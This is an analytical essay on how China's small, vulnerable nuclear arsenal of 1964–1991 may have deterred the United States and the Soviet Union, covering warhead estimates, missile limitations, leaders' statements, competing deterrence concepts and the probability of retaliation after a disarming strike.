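# How China's small nuclear arsenal deterred the United States and the Soviet Union, and whether a lagging AI power could do the same

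## China's arsenal and its two stronger opponents, 1964–1991

The People's Republic of China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at the Lop Nor test site in Xinjiang, in western China. From then until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had far larger nuclear arsenals than China, and for part of that time both were its enemies. China's weapons were few, slow to launch and vulnerable to attack before launch, yet neither country ever struck them. Scholars disagree about how much those weapons contributed to that restraint. The answer bears on whether a state whose artificial intelligence trails that of its rivals could protect itself in a similar way.

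### How China came to face both superpowers

The United States was China's earlier enemy. Chinese and American troops fought each other in the Korean War of 1950–53, and the United States afterwards protected the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. China was then allied with the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012) dates the leadership's decision to pursue a bomb to May 1958. Soviet specialists helped at first. According to the encyclopaedia article *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*, the two governments then quarrelled over ideology and strategy, and the Soviet Union withheld the plans for an atomic bomb, cancelled its agreement on nuclear technology and began to withdraw its advisers in 1960. By the mid-1960s both countries were building up forces along their border. After fighting there, the Soviet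 Union threatened China's nuclear sites in the summer of 1969.

During the 1970s China's relations with the United States improved while its relations with the Soviet Union worsened. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the two countries opened full diplomatic relations in January 1979, largely because both were hostile to Moscow. The Soviet border stayed heavily armed. *China's Strategic Missile Programs* (Hua 1998) dates China's effort to improve relations with both powers from 1980. China therefore had nuclear weapons while facing two hostile superpowers only from roughly 1964 to 1972, when its force was weakest.

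### The basic terms

*Deterrence* means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The opponent has to believe that some of the weapons will survive an attack, that they will reach their targets and that someone will give the order to fire them. *Compellence* means using threats to make an opponent do something, such as open negotiations. It is generally harder than deterrence because the opponent has to change course publicly, whereas a state that has been deterred can claim it never meant to attack.

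*Retaliation* is a state's counterattack after it has been attacked. *Counterforce* means targeting an opponent's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A *disarming strike* is the extreme case of counterforce, a first attack meant to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Between two states with huge arsenals, destroying half the enemy's missiles might still serve some military purpose, but a disarming strike has to destroy every missile, since a single survivor can destroy a city.

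A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival that is not about to attack from becoming more dangerous later. The historian William Burr shows in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, a collection of declassified documents, that American officials weighed such an attack on China's nuclear plants in 1964. Burr calls the option "preemptive", but "preventive" is more exact because China was not about to attack anyone.

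### The size of the three arsenals

The American figures are the most reliable. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), published by NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, gives the official total for every year from 1962. The Soviet figures below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, in which CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, reproduces yearly estimates by the nuclear weapons researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. Only outside estimates exist for China, and they differ a good deal.

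| Year | United States | Soviet Union | China (range of estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 29,463 | 5,221 | 1 |
| 1969 | 27,552 | 10,538 | about 50 |
| 1974 | 28,537 | 17,385 | 75–170 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 | 151–425 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 | about 230–435 |

The low Chinese figures for 1974 and 1985 come from *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, a 2010 article by the political scientists Fravel and Medeiros that is the fullest account of the force's weaknesses. The article estimates that China had about 75 warheads and some tens of gravity bombs (bombs dropped from aircraft) in 1974, and up to 151 warheads in 1985, about half as many as Britain or France. The high figures, and the only figures for 1964 and 1969, come from CNDP. Another compilation, *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, falls in between, with 222 warheads for 1985 and 234 for 1995. The low figure for 1991 is a rounded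 value between those two. The 1974 figures may differ partly because Fravel and Medeiros count gravity bombs separately.

The high figures deserve less trust. Norris and Kristensen cut their estimate of China's arsenal from 400 warheads to 200 in 2006 after receiving new information, and Kristensen has described past American assessments of the Chinese stockpile as "highly excessive". China publishes nothing that could be used to check these estimates. For the Soviet column, Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) warns of great uncertainty about non-strategic weapons, meaning the shorter-range ones for use on or near a battlefield. Warheads also differ widely in power, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) points out, so a count is only a rough measure of what an arsenal could destroy.

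Fravel and Medeiros put each superpower's arsenal in the mid-1980s at more than fifty times the size of China's. That holds even on the highest estimate of China's arsenal, 425 warheads, which would make the American stockpile 55 times as large. If China had 151 warheads, the American stockpile was about 155 times as large and the Soviet one about 260 times. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world has built some 125,000 warheads since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 percent of them, and China built about 610.

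### Missiles, bombers and one submarine

A warhead does little to deter an opponent unless it can reach something the opponent values, and for a long time China's could not reach very far. Most of its warheads were meant for the Dongfeng ("East Wind", or DF) missiles. The DF-2, which China fired with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966, had a range of only a little over 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach parts of Japan and Korea.

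The DF-3 first flew in December 1966, according to the Wisconsin Project (2017). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dates the first deployment of the DF-3A version to 1971. It had a range of 3,000 kilometres and carried a single 3.3-megaton warhead, about 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The DF-4 first flew in January 1970 and had a range of 5,500 kilometres. SIPRI says it entered service in 1980, but Fravel and Medeiros include it in the force before then. Either way, China had only tens of DF-3s and DF-4s combined before the 1980s, and their likely targets were in the Soviet Far East and at American bases around the western Pacific.

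The DF-5 was the first Chinese missile that could strike Moscow or Washington. It first flew in September 1971, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) date the deployment of the DF-5A version to 1981. They give it a range of 12,000 kilometres and a warhead of four to five megatons. For some seventeen years after its first nuclear test in 1964, China had no deployed missile that could strike either capital. Any fear of Chinese retaliation in Washington had to rest on the danger to American forces and allies in Asia. China reportedly still had only four DF-5s in the early 1990s, and the force reached about twenty later in that decade.

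Aircraft did not make up for this. China may have built as many as 130 gravity bombs, but its main nuclear bomber, the H-6, could reach only the Soviet Far East or Japan. The air force parked its bombers without shelters, seldom put them on alert and gave their crews very little training. Fravel and Medeiros judge that most of the planes would probably never have reached their targets.

China had one nuclear-powered missile submarine, of the Xia class, which Fravel and Medeiros say it launched in 1985. Missile submarines are valuable because they are very hard for an attacker to find, and Britain and France had theirs at sea by the early 1970s. China had repeated problems testing its submarine's missile, the JL-1. The submarine made no deterrent patrols (voyages with nuclear missiles ready to fire) before its refit in the mid-1990s.

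### Why the force was vulnerable

The worst problem was how long the missiles took to launch. China's older missiles burned liquid fuel, and some used propellants that could not stay in the tanks, so crews had to fuel those missiles shortly before launch. The army kept most of the missiles in caves. To fire one, a crew had to roll it out, stand it upright and prepare it in the open, where an attacker could hit it.

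Fravel and Medeiros considered the DF-5 even more vulnerable, because it stood in a fixed silo and its fuelling was especially long and dangerous. The encyclopaedia article *DF 5*, a weak source, puts the fuelling time at 30 to 60 minutes. An American land-based missile needs about half an hour to reach China, so a DF-5 crew that began fuelling when the Americans launched might not have finished before the missile arrived.

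In practice the crew would have started later than that, because China had no system to warn it of incoming missiles. Its air bases and launch sites also had no medium- or long-range air defences. The army passed its orders mainly by radio. A first strike could have knocked out the transmitters, and atmospheric disturbance from nuclear explosions could have blocked the signals of any that survived. A missile crew might have survived an attack with its weapon intact but never received the order to fire. China did not complete a national network for detecting nuclear explosions on its own soil until the late 1980s, so leaders in Beijing might also have been slow to learn what had been hit.

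China had no comparable means of attacking its opponents' weapons. NTI's *China Missile Overview* describes the older missiles as relatively inaccurate. An inaccurate missile with a very large warhead can hit a city but is poorly suited to destroying a protected silo. With a few dozen such missiles against thousands of enemy warheads, China could not disarm either opponent. It could only threaten to strike back with whatever survived an attack.

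Limited money and technology explain some of this weakness, but Fravel and Medeiros point out that China had enough fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that go into bombs) for a larger arsenal and did not build one. Its leaders' beliefs about what deterrence required explain much of the rest.

### Why the absence of an attack does not prove that deterrence worked

Neither superpower attacked China in these years, but the claim that China's nuclear weapons deterred them needs more support than it usually gets. Deterrence worked only if an opponent seriously considered attacking, expected Chinese nuclear retaliation, and held back for that reason. There would also have been no attack if the opponent had never wanted one or had held back for other reasons.

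The American documents show how easily restraint can be mistaken for deterrence. Burr reproduces the record of a meeting of President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers on 15 September 1964. By then the administration had provisionally ruled out a strike on China's nuclear plants. China's first test was still a month away, so a Chinese nuclear weapon could not have restrained the United States. Earlier that year Robert Johnson, a China expert at the State Department, had argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify an attack with "great political costs or high military risks".

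The test did not settle the argument in Washington either. In December 1964 George Rathjens, an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, disputed that conclusion and saw more to gain from an attack. A presidential committee on the spread of nuclear weapons considered recommending an attack but left it out of its final report in January 1965. The United States held back both before and after China had the bomb, so it is hard to treat the bomb as the cause, at least that early.

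Decades without an attack are compatible with both of the theories that Wu, a scholar of China's nuclear strategy, treats as the extremes of the debate over China's nuclear deterrent. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that the United States can disarm China and could use that ability for coercion, which Wu takes to mean that China has no nuclear deterrent at all. Avery Goldstein holds that even a weak force deters, because the attacker's leaders cannot be sure of destroying every weapon.

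The American deliberations before China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the Soviet threats of 1969 are better evidence about deterrence than all the quiet years together, because in both cases an opponent thought seriously about attacking and left some record of its reasons. We can examine what its leaders feared, whether they discussed Chinese retaliation, and whether their behaviour changed as the arsenal grew. The Soviet case also shows that deterrence can be partial, since China's bombs may have helped discourage a strike but did not stop Moscow from making threats.

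## What minimum deterrence means and what China's leaders believed

For decades China's leaders said that a few nuclear weapons would be enough. Most Western writers call this belief minimum deterrence or something similar, though Wu notes how much their terms vary. Each term sets a different test for whether a force is good enough to deter, and China's force in the 1960s and 1970s passed some of these tests and failed others.

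### How many weapons are enough

*Minimum deterrence* means deterring attack by threatening the least damage that suffices, with the fewest nuclear weapons possible. This definition is close to the one in a glossary that American and Chinese experts published together in 2008. The definition doesn't specify a number of weapons, and writers have given very different ones. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that a small country could deter the Soviet Union with a single hydrogen bomb if it was certain to hit Moscow with it. The Chinese physicist Li Bin, in his introduction to Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), puts the requirement at about 100 surviving weapons. Li uses "minimum" to describe the weapons' purpose, which is only to deter nuclear attack.

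Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, thought deterrence required less than either of them did. In 1981 he argued that an attacker will hold back even if it thinks retaliation is merely possible, because hardly any gain is worth the loss of a few cities and no attacker can be sure of destroying every weapon. He concluded that an arsenal's size, layout and readiness to fire make little difference, and that a state that keeps adding weapons is wasting its money.

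McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1983 that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist, whatever policy their owner follows. He called this effect *existential deterrence*. It differs from minimum deterrence, which is a policy about how much to build. Bundy was writing about crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, and he thought that uncertainty about what could happen had restrained both sides in each of them.

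*Assured retaliation* means deterring attack with a small number of weapons expected to survive a first strike and cause unacceptable damage. *Assured destruction*, the standard associated with the two superpowers, requires enough surviving weapons to destroy the attacker as a functioning society. *Limited deterrence* means holding enough varied nuclear forces to respond at each level of a nuclear war and deny the opponent victory. It requires small weapons for the battlefield, accurate ones for military targets, and missiles that can reach cities.

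| Concept | Weapons that must survive | What they must hit | What the opponent must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential deterrence | No set number | Nothing in particular | A war could end in nuclear disaster whatever anyone plans |
| Minimum deterrence | From one to about 100, depending on the author | Cities | Retaliation is possible (Waltz) or certain (Brodie), and even a little would cost too much |
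| Assured retaliation | A few, reliably | Cities or military targets | Some weapons will survive and do unacceptable damage |
| Assured destruction | Against a large country, probably hundreds | Cities and industry | Retaliation is certain and would destroy its society |
| Limited deterrence | Enough of several kinds for each stage of a war | Military targets as well as cities | It cannot win at any level of fighting |

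Suppose a state has 20 single-warhead missiles and its rival has 1,000. The rival can aim ten warheads at each of the 20 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Suppose also that each of the 20 has a one in ten chance of surviving, independently of the others. On average two would survive, and there would be a 12 percent chance that none did. Waltz and Bundy would expect the rival to hold back, because there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one missile survived and could be fired at a city. The force would still fail the standard of assured retaliation, because of the 12 percent chance that the state would have nothing left to retaliate with.

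If the weaker state now hides its 20 missiles well enough to give each an even chance of surviving, ten survive on average, and the chance of losing all 20 falls to about one in a million. The state has achieved assured retaliation without building more missiles. It has not achieved assured destruction, because ten warheads could kill millions of people but not destroy a country the size of the Soviet Union. It also lacks limited deterrence, because if the rival used one small nuclear weapon against a military base, the state could only do nothing or destroy a city and expect to lose its own cities in return.

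The example is close to China's real position in the late 1990s. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, Americans used to call China "that country with 20 nuclear weapons", after the number of warheads it could supposedly deliver to the United States.

### What Mao, Zhou and Deng said

Fravel and Medeiros searched Chinese editions of the leaders' speeches, memoirs and chronologies for remarks about nuclear weapons and found few. Mao Zedong, who led China until his death in 1976, mostly spoke of the bomb as protection against bullying. In 1954 he complained that the "imperialists", meaning the Americans, bullied China because they thought it had so little. In a 1956 speech he said China could not do without the bomb if it wanted the bullying to stop. In 1958 he told the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, that "we should build a few".

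Mao thought China could not ignore the atomic bomb, even though he had called it a "paper tiger" and held that people, not weapons, decided wars. During the Korean War he wrote that China had no atomic weapons, so if the United States used them, China "can only allow it to strike". In 1970 he told North Vietnamese visitors that nobody dared to start a world war because the major powers had nuclear weapons.

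Mao did not want a large arsenal. In 1960 he said that China might produce a few atomic bombs and would keep them for defense. In 1965, a few months after the first test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow, "We don't wish to have too many atomic bombs ourselves," and added that a few would be fine. He reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, no one could bomb his cities. That story comes from Richard Nixon's memoirs, so it is weak evidence, and as late as 1968 Mao described China as a non-nuclear power.

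Mao's premier, Zhou Enlai, said in 1970 that China did not intend to intimidate anyone, so it did not need many weapons. He added that China must still build "a certain number of a certain quality and a certain variety", which could describe almost any arsenal.

Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, told Chile's foreign minister in 1978 that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. He gave his fullest statement to the Canadian prime minister in 1983. He said that France and China each had a few weapons, and that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation". He called even a few weapons "a kind of restraining force". Deng was less definite on other occasions. In 1981 he said that China would have more weapons if its opponents had more, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed and modest requirement.

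None of these men explained how China would ensure that a few weapons survived, or how much damage Washington or Moscow would find unacceptable. Fravel and Medeiros found no evidence that Mao or Deng had any view on what a credible second strike would require in practice. The leaders left that to weapons scientists. The most detailed guidance came in 1981, seventeen years after the first test, from General Zhang Aiping, who became defence minister the next year. He wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack and that crews could prepare faster, and said accuracy could wait until China had solved those two problems.

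The statements agree well enough to show that Chinese leaders thought deterrence required few weapons. "Some retaliation" is a modest threat, and Mao's six bombs, if he ever mentioned them, are fewer than the lowest estimate of what China had by the 1970s. But a government with few weapons has an obvious reason to tell foreign visitors that a few are enough. Deng also asked for a "few but capable" force in 1978, and that instruction deserves more weight because he was giving his own officials guidelines for future missiles, not trying to impress anyone abroad.

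### Which label fits China

Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's nuclear weapons, is the main advocate of the minimum deterrence reading. In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, he argues that Chinese leaders thought deterrence depended little on the size, configuration or readiness of their forces. That is nearly Waltz's position. Lewis's evidence is mostly the weapons China built and how it handled them. In the dissertation version, he counted about 80 deployed warheads, which China kept in storage and off alert, and no tactical weapons. China kept to this pattern as the threats against it changed, so he concluded that its restraint was a choice.

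Fravel and Medeiros reasonably object that Lewis inferred the belief from the size of the force. If we know what the leaders believed only from counting their missiles, we cannot use the belief to explain the count. A government that wanted 500 missiles but could afford only 50 would have the same force. Lewis himself conceded that the leadership's inner deliberations are "only barely perceptible". His later *China's Nuclear Idiosyncrasies and Their Challenges* (Lewis, 2013) suggests that the belief came from the Korean War, when American nuclear threats did not change Chinese policy, and from Mao's teaching that "men and politics" decide wars. This history makes his reading more plausible, but it is not direct evidence of how China's leaders decided how many missiles to build.

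Fravel and Medeiros prefer the term "assured retaliation" to "minimum deterrence." They start from the leaders' words and also use Chinese military textbooks. In the 1987 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the Chinese army's first comprehensive book on strategy since 1949, China's missile force strikes only after an enemy nuclear attack, and its targets include enemy troops and weapons as well as economic power. Fravel and Medeiros take minimum deterrence to imply attacks only on cities and a set number of weapons, and China had committed itself to neither.

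Their case is weak on timing, because the textbooks that separate assured retaliation from minimum deterrence date from 1987 and later and provide little evidence about the force China had in 1969. By their own account, that force was highly vulnerable, so retaliation was not assured. Deng and Zhang wanted assured retaliation for the future, but minimum deterrence in Waltz's sense better describes what China had in the years when it had most to fear.

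The concept also fits arsenals of almost any size. The Belfer Center's 2015 policy brief *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* forecast only a modest expansion. The American defence department estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads by May 2023. That growth need not mean a new strategy, because as American weapons and missile defences improve, China needs more warheads to ensure that some get through. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, read some four dozen Chinese publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and found none that called for matching the United States overall. But if both 20 missiles and 1,000 warheads count as assured retaliation, the term describes how China means to use its weapons but is of very little help in predicting how many it will build.

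Alastair Iain Johnston's *China's New "Old Thinking"* (1995) reports that Chinese military strategists had developed a more ambitious concept, limited deterrence, over the previous five to ten years. They wanted China to be able to inflict serious damage at every level of a nuclear war. That would have required tactical nuclear weapons, early-warning satellites and some ability to destroy enemy weapons. Johnston's evidence shows what these officers and scholars thought China should have. China's leaders did not adopt the idea, and the country did not build a force to match. Fravel and Medeiros sensibly conclude from this that China's strategy might have been quite different if the military had had more say.

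Lewis recounts that a quarrel over whether to include "minimum deterrence" held up the joint glossary for many months. The Americans had found the term in Chinese writings and thought it significant. The Chinese experts disliked the proposed definition and the suggestion that the term might describe China's policy. The published entry states that there is no consensus on the definition and that the term sometimes refers to France.

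Li Bin focuses on what the weapons were for. In a 2006 article, he called China's strategy "counter nuclear coercion" because Mao had worried so much about blackmail. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, helps explain his choice of term. It suggests using overwhelming force to frighten someone into submission, and it does not appear in Mao's selected military works. China officially opposed "nuclear deterrence" until 1996, three decades after it acquired the bomb.

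In Li and Zhao, Li argues that deterrence and compellence are often impossible to separate. He imagines a country that seizes a neighbour's territory with conventional forces and then threatens nuclear attack if the neighbour tries to take it back. Considered alone, the nuclear threat is deterrence, because it is meant to stop the neighbour from acting, but combined with the invasion it is also compellence, because it forces the neighbour to accept the loss of its land.

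This account captures what Mao talked about most, but it is compatible with the other labels because it doesn't specify how many weapons are needed to resist coercion. Li also says that China's arsenal does not exceed what minimum deterrence needs. That is true, but by his own figure of 100 surviving warheads, the arsenal fell far short for a long time. Even in 1985, on the low estimate of the arsenal, two-thirds of China's warheads would have had to survive a first strike to leave 100.

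Scholars who think nuclear weapons transformed relations between states disagree about what a force like China's can do. Waltz and a minority of others thought a small and vulnerable arsenal was sufficient. Most, including Robert Jervis, thought stalemate begins only when both sides have an assured ability to retaliate. China built its Cold War force as though Waltz were right, and most of its leaders' remarks fit his view. But whether he was right depends on what leaders in Washington and Moscow believed, which we can't learn from Chinese speeches.

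### Whether China chose a small force

A simpler explanation for all this is that China was poor and technically backward. Soviet help ended during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign to industrialise quickly. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Future of Chinese Deterrence Strategy* describes Chinese strategists as once "severely constrained by technological limitations" and gaining a wider range of choices only by about 2000. On this view, Mao and Deng defended a small arsenal as good strategy because China could not build a larger one.

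Poverty explains part of the record. The DF-5 was large, complicated and new, and Fravel and Medeiros accept that scarce resources may have slowed its deployment. They add that its intended target was the United States, which China did not see as a growing nuclear threat in the 1980s, so China may have been in little hurry to deploy it.

Inability to build more is a poor explanation for China's small numbers of DF-3 and DF-4 missiles. By the 1970s China had developed both missiles and begun to deploy them, and it could have produced them in quantity. Yet their numbers grew slowly, even though they could reach the Soviet Union, China's main enemy at the time. Official defence spending took between 14 and 26 percent of the government's budget from 1967 to 1982, so the armed forces were not short of money in general. These figures are not conclusive, because China also had a vast conventional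 army to feed and equip, but they make it hard to believe that China could not have built a few dozen more missiles.

Bomb material limited China's arsenal less than money did. Lewis estimates that China could have made about 500 warheads if it produced about two tons of plutonium in all and used four kilograms in each. China had not yet produced some of that plutonium in the 1970s, but 500 is more than three times the low estimate of its arsenal in 1985.

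China also decided against deploying the neutron bomb, which it had developed by the mid-1980s. This low-yield weapon kills mainly by radiation and would have suited an attack on columns of Soviet tanks. Li says that the government studied the technology for fear of falling behind, then chose not to manufacture the bomb, in keeping with its no-first-use policy. Fravel and Medeiros are less sure of the reason, but suggest that leaders may have been unwilling to let field commanders decide when to fire it.

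The best evidence that China kept its nuclear arsenal small by choice comes from later, when money was no longer the problem. China's defence budget grew quickly from the late 1990s. Its conventionally armed short- and medium-range missiles increased from a few hundred to perhaps 1,500 by 2010, while its nuclear force grew slowly. A government that had wanted a big nuclear arsenal all along would probably have started building one then.

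Bureaucratic politics may also have mattered. In 1961 military leaders and the officials in charge of arms production wanted to cut the nuclear and missile programmes to pay for ships, tanks and aircraft. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programmes, persuaded the party leadership to put them first, arguing that they would advance Chinese science and technology as a whole. Lewis thinks this victory helped to keep the arsenal small because it left the weapons in the hands of scientists and engineers, who were more interested in designing new missiles than in buying large numbers of existing ones.

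Fravel and Medeiros attribute China's small and vulnerable force both to its leaders' beliefs and to a military that had neither the people nor the freedom to think about nuclear strategy. The Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966, contributed to the second problem. The Academy of Military Sciences, the army's main research institute, had a staff of 1,000 before 1966 and an authorised staff of 300 by 1969. A generation of officers received no formal training in strategy. The Second Artillery, the branch that operated the missiles, had no research office at its headquarters until 1978 and did not produce a systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s. Secrecy was so strict that many of its officers could not tell their families what they did. Nobody in the army was in a position to tell Mao or Deng that their ideas about deterrence needed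 to be developed further.

So China seems to have chosen a small arsenal, but there is much less reason to think it chose a vulnerable one. A government that wants only a few missiles has more reason than most to protect each of them, and Zhang put survival near the top of the priorities he set out in 1981. China's military leaders had wanted mobile missiles since the 1970s, but the country did not begin to deploy road-mobile intercontinental missiles until the 2000s. The force was weak in 1969 largely because China still lacked the necessary technology and planning.

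## How doubt about a disarming strike deters

Although China could not count on its missiles surviving an attack, no attacker could be sure of destroying all of them. Strategists call the attacker's doubt *first-strike uncertainty*. The political scientist Devin Hagerty introduced the term in a study of a crisis between India and Pakistan, and he thought a "seed of doubt" in the minds of the attacker's leaders would be enough to deter them. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, treats it as the probability that a state that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation, and asks how high that probability has to be to deter an attack.

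### The argument and where it can fail

The reasoning is close to Waltz's and has three premises. An attacker cannot be sure of destroying every weapon. One surviving warhead could destroy a city. Nothing the attacker is likely to gain is worth a city. If all three are true, a sensible attacker will hold back even when its strike would probably succeed.

There is good evidence that finding every weapon is hard. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Wu notes that there is no evidence they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But he warns against assuming that China's missiles would be as hard to find, because American intelligence agencies put much more peacetime effort into tracking them than they had into tracking the Scuds. The main problem is that being unsure of finding every weapon may not be enough to deter an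 attacker. No attacker is ever certain of success, and a 1 percent chance of retaliation is very different from a 50 percent chance.

A large warhead can destroy a city, but a missile that survives an attack may not reach one. Its crew must receive the order and launch it, and the missile must work and get past any defences. Deterrence also depends on which cities are in range. Until China deployed the DF-5, a surviving missile could have hit a city in Japan but not one on the American mainland, and American leaders would perhaps have dreaded losing an American city more.

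The claim that no gain is worth a city is the easiest to dispute, because the alternative to attacking may not be continued peace. Leaders who expect a war anyway will compare attacking now with fighting later. If they think the rival will soon be able to destroy ten of their cities, they may accept some risk of losing one today. This is the usual argument for a preventive attack, which is most tempting while the rival's arsenal is small and growing.

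A strong state may also benefit from being able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's weapons. Talmadge (2019) describes the American case for *damage limitation*, which means destroying a nuclear opponent's weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight to reduce the harm they can do. If this meant the United States would suffer less in a nuclear war, it could tolerate more risk of one than China could. Supporters think this could deter China from starting even a conventional conflict and help the United States get its way in a crisis. So China's few weapons might deter a disarming strike but still leave China open to pressure.

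American promises to protect allies add to what Washington might hope to gain from a disarming strike. The United States threatens to answer a conventional attack on an ally with a nuclear first strike. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank, points out that opponents will believe this threat only if the strike looks likely to disarm them, since otherwise the United States would be risking New York to defend Seoul. The United States therefore keeps a force large and accurate enough that an opponent must take the threat of a first strike seriously.

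Even if all three premises are true, the attacker's leaders still have to see the risk. Deterrence depends on how likely they think retaliation is, and they may be wrong. An overconfident government could attack a force that is able to hit back, and a cautious one could be deterred by missiles that don't work.

### The chance that one warhead arrives

Suppose a state has *n* missiles with one warhead each. An attacker destroys each missile with probability *k*, and each survivor reaches its target with probability *r*. Any one missile then has a probability of (1 − *k*)*r* of both surviving and arriving. If what happens to each missile is independent of what happens to the others, the probability that at least one warhead arrives is:

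P = 1 − (1 − (1 − *k*)*r*)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, and each survivor has a 60 percent chance of getting through, each missile has a 6 percent chance of hitting its target. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.94 to the 20th power, or about 29 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 71 percent. The earlier example's 88 percent was the chance that at least one missile survived, whether or not it got through. If the attacker's chance of destroying each missile rises to 99 percent, the chance of at least one hit falls to about 11 percent.

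The table shows the chance that at least one warhead reaches its target, for forces of different sizes, again assuming that 60 percent of survivors do. The first two rows match the size of China's DF-5 force in the early and late 1990s.

| Missiles | 50% chance of destroying each | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| 20 | over 99% | 71% | 46% | 11% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 45% |
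| 200 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 70% |

If the attacker's chance of destroying each missile rises from 90 to 99 percent, the average number of survivors falls by a factor of ten. The weaker state would then need about 206 missiles instead of 20 to restore a 71 percent chance of retaliation.

The attacker's strike also has to be almost perfect. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, wrote that "only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation" was enough to deter the Russians, though reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. His figure was a rule of thumb about whether the United States would choose to retaliate, not whether its weapons would survive. But if we apply it to survival, an attacker facing 20 missiles would need about a 99.7 percent chance of destroying each one to bring the risk of retaliation below 5 percent.

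Even an 11 percent risk is serious when the possible loss is so large. If every warhead that arrived killed a million people, the attacker in that example would suffer an average of 120,000 deaths, although it would most likely suffer none. At the 90 percent rate, the average would be 1.2 million. Few aims in foreign policy are worth either number of deaths, but a government that expected to lose many millions of people in a later war might decide that the attack was worth the risk.

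### Why the missiles must not all fail together

The formula assumes that losing one missile doesn't make losing another more likely. But real forces have weaknesses that all their weapons share. A state could lose its whole force at once if a spy hands over a list of every site, or if an attack destroys the only system for sending launch orders.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker finds and destroys all 20 missiles and a 10 percent chance that it finds none. An average of two missiles still survive, but the chance that at least one warhead arrives falls from 71 percent to 10 percent. In a less extreme case, there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker has found all the missiles and destroys them all, and a 50 percent chance that it destroys each missile with only 80 percent probability. The average number of survivors is again two, and the chance of retaliation is 46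 percent. The average number of survivors is therefore a poor guide to how well a small force deters.

The way China controlled its weapons created this kind of risk. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program*, China kept its warheads in a central depot and its missiles in garrisons around the country. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, and the Central Military Commission both had to agree before the army could put nuclear weapons on alert or launch them. These arrangements made an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely, but they also meant that an attacker might have stopped most of the missiles without finding them, by destroying the depot or cutting off the leaders.

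The launch sites were another shared weakness. Wu explains that Chinese missiles could fire only from sites the army had surveyed in advance. In theory, an attacker could have made the surviving missiles useless by destroying all those sites. China planned to disperse its missiles and fit their warheads if it saw signs of a coming attack, so these weaknesses would have mattered most in a surprise attack.

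The attacker can also suffer shared failures. It might overlook an entire missile brigade, or the same fault might disable many of its own warheads. Either failure would leave far more than two Chinese missiles. But if deterrence rests on the threat of losing one city, those extra missiles do not make up for a greater risk that none survive, because the tenth surviving missile adds much less to the threat than the first.

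The formula also assumes that the attacker knows how many missiles there are. If it destroys each of 20 known missiles with 99 percent probability, but there is one more that it does not know about, the chance that at least one warhead arrives rises from 11 percent to about 65 percent. Outsiders had good reason to worry about missing some of China's missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2021) recounts that in 1984 the American Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and projected that it could have more than 800 by 1994. China never came near 800. An agency with such a wide range could hardly have promised a president that it knew where every weapon was, and this helps to explain why China relied so heavily on hiding its weapons.

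### Goldstein against Lieber and Press

Avery Goldstein, an American political scientist, argued in *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000) that even China's weak force could deter. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in their 2006 article *The End of MAD?* (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction) that the United States could disarm and coerce China.

Part of this dispute is about how much risk leaders will accept, which estimates of missile accuracy cannot settle. Blair and Yali (2006), in *Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, answered that a first strike might always fail unexpectedly and bring severe damage on the United States. They understood Lieber and Press to believe that this risk alone would not stop American leaders from "rolling the dice". Goldstein, by contrast, argues that this kind of doubt is what deters leaders.

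The Pentagon also objected to the article. An assistant secretary of defence called it "an erroneous inference" to say that the United States was pursuing a first-strike strategy, and pointed to large cuts in its strategic forces. His reply was about American intentions and left the question of capability open, since a country that has cut its arsenal to a few thousand warheads can still aim a hundred of them at each of 20 missiles.

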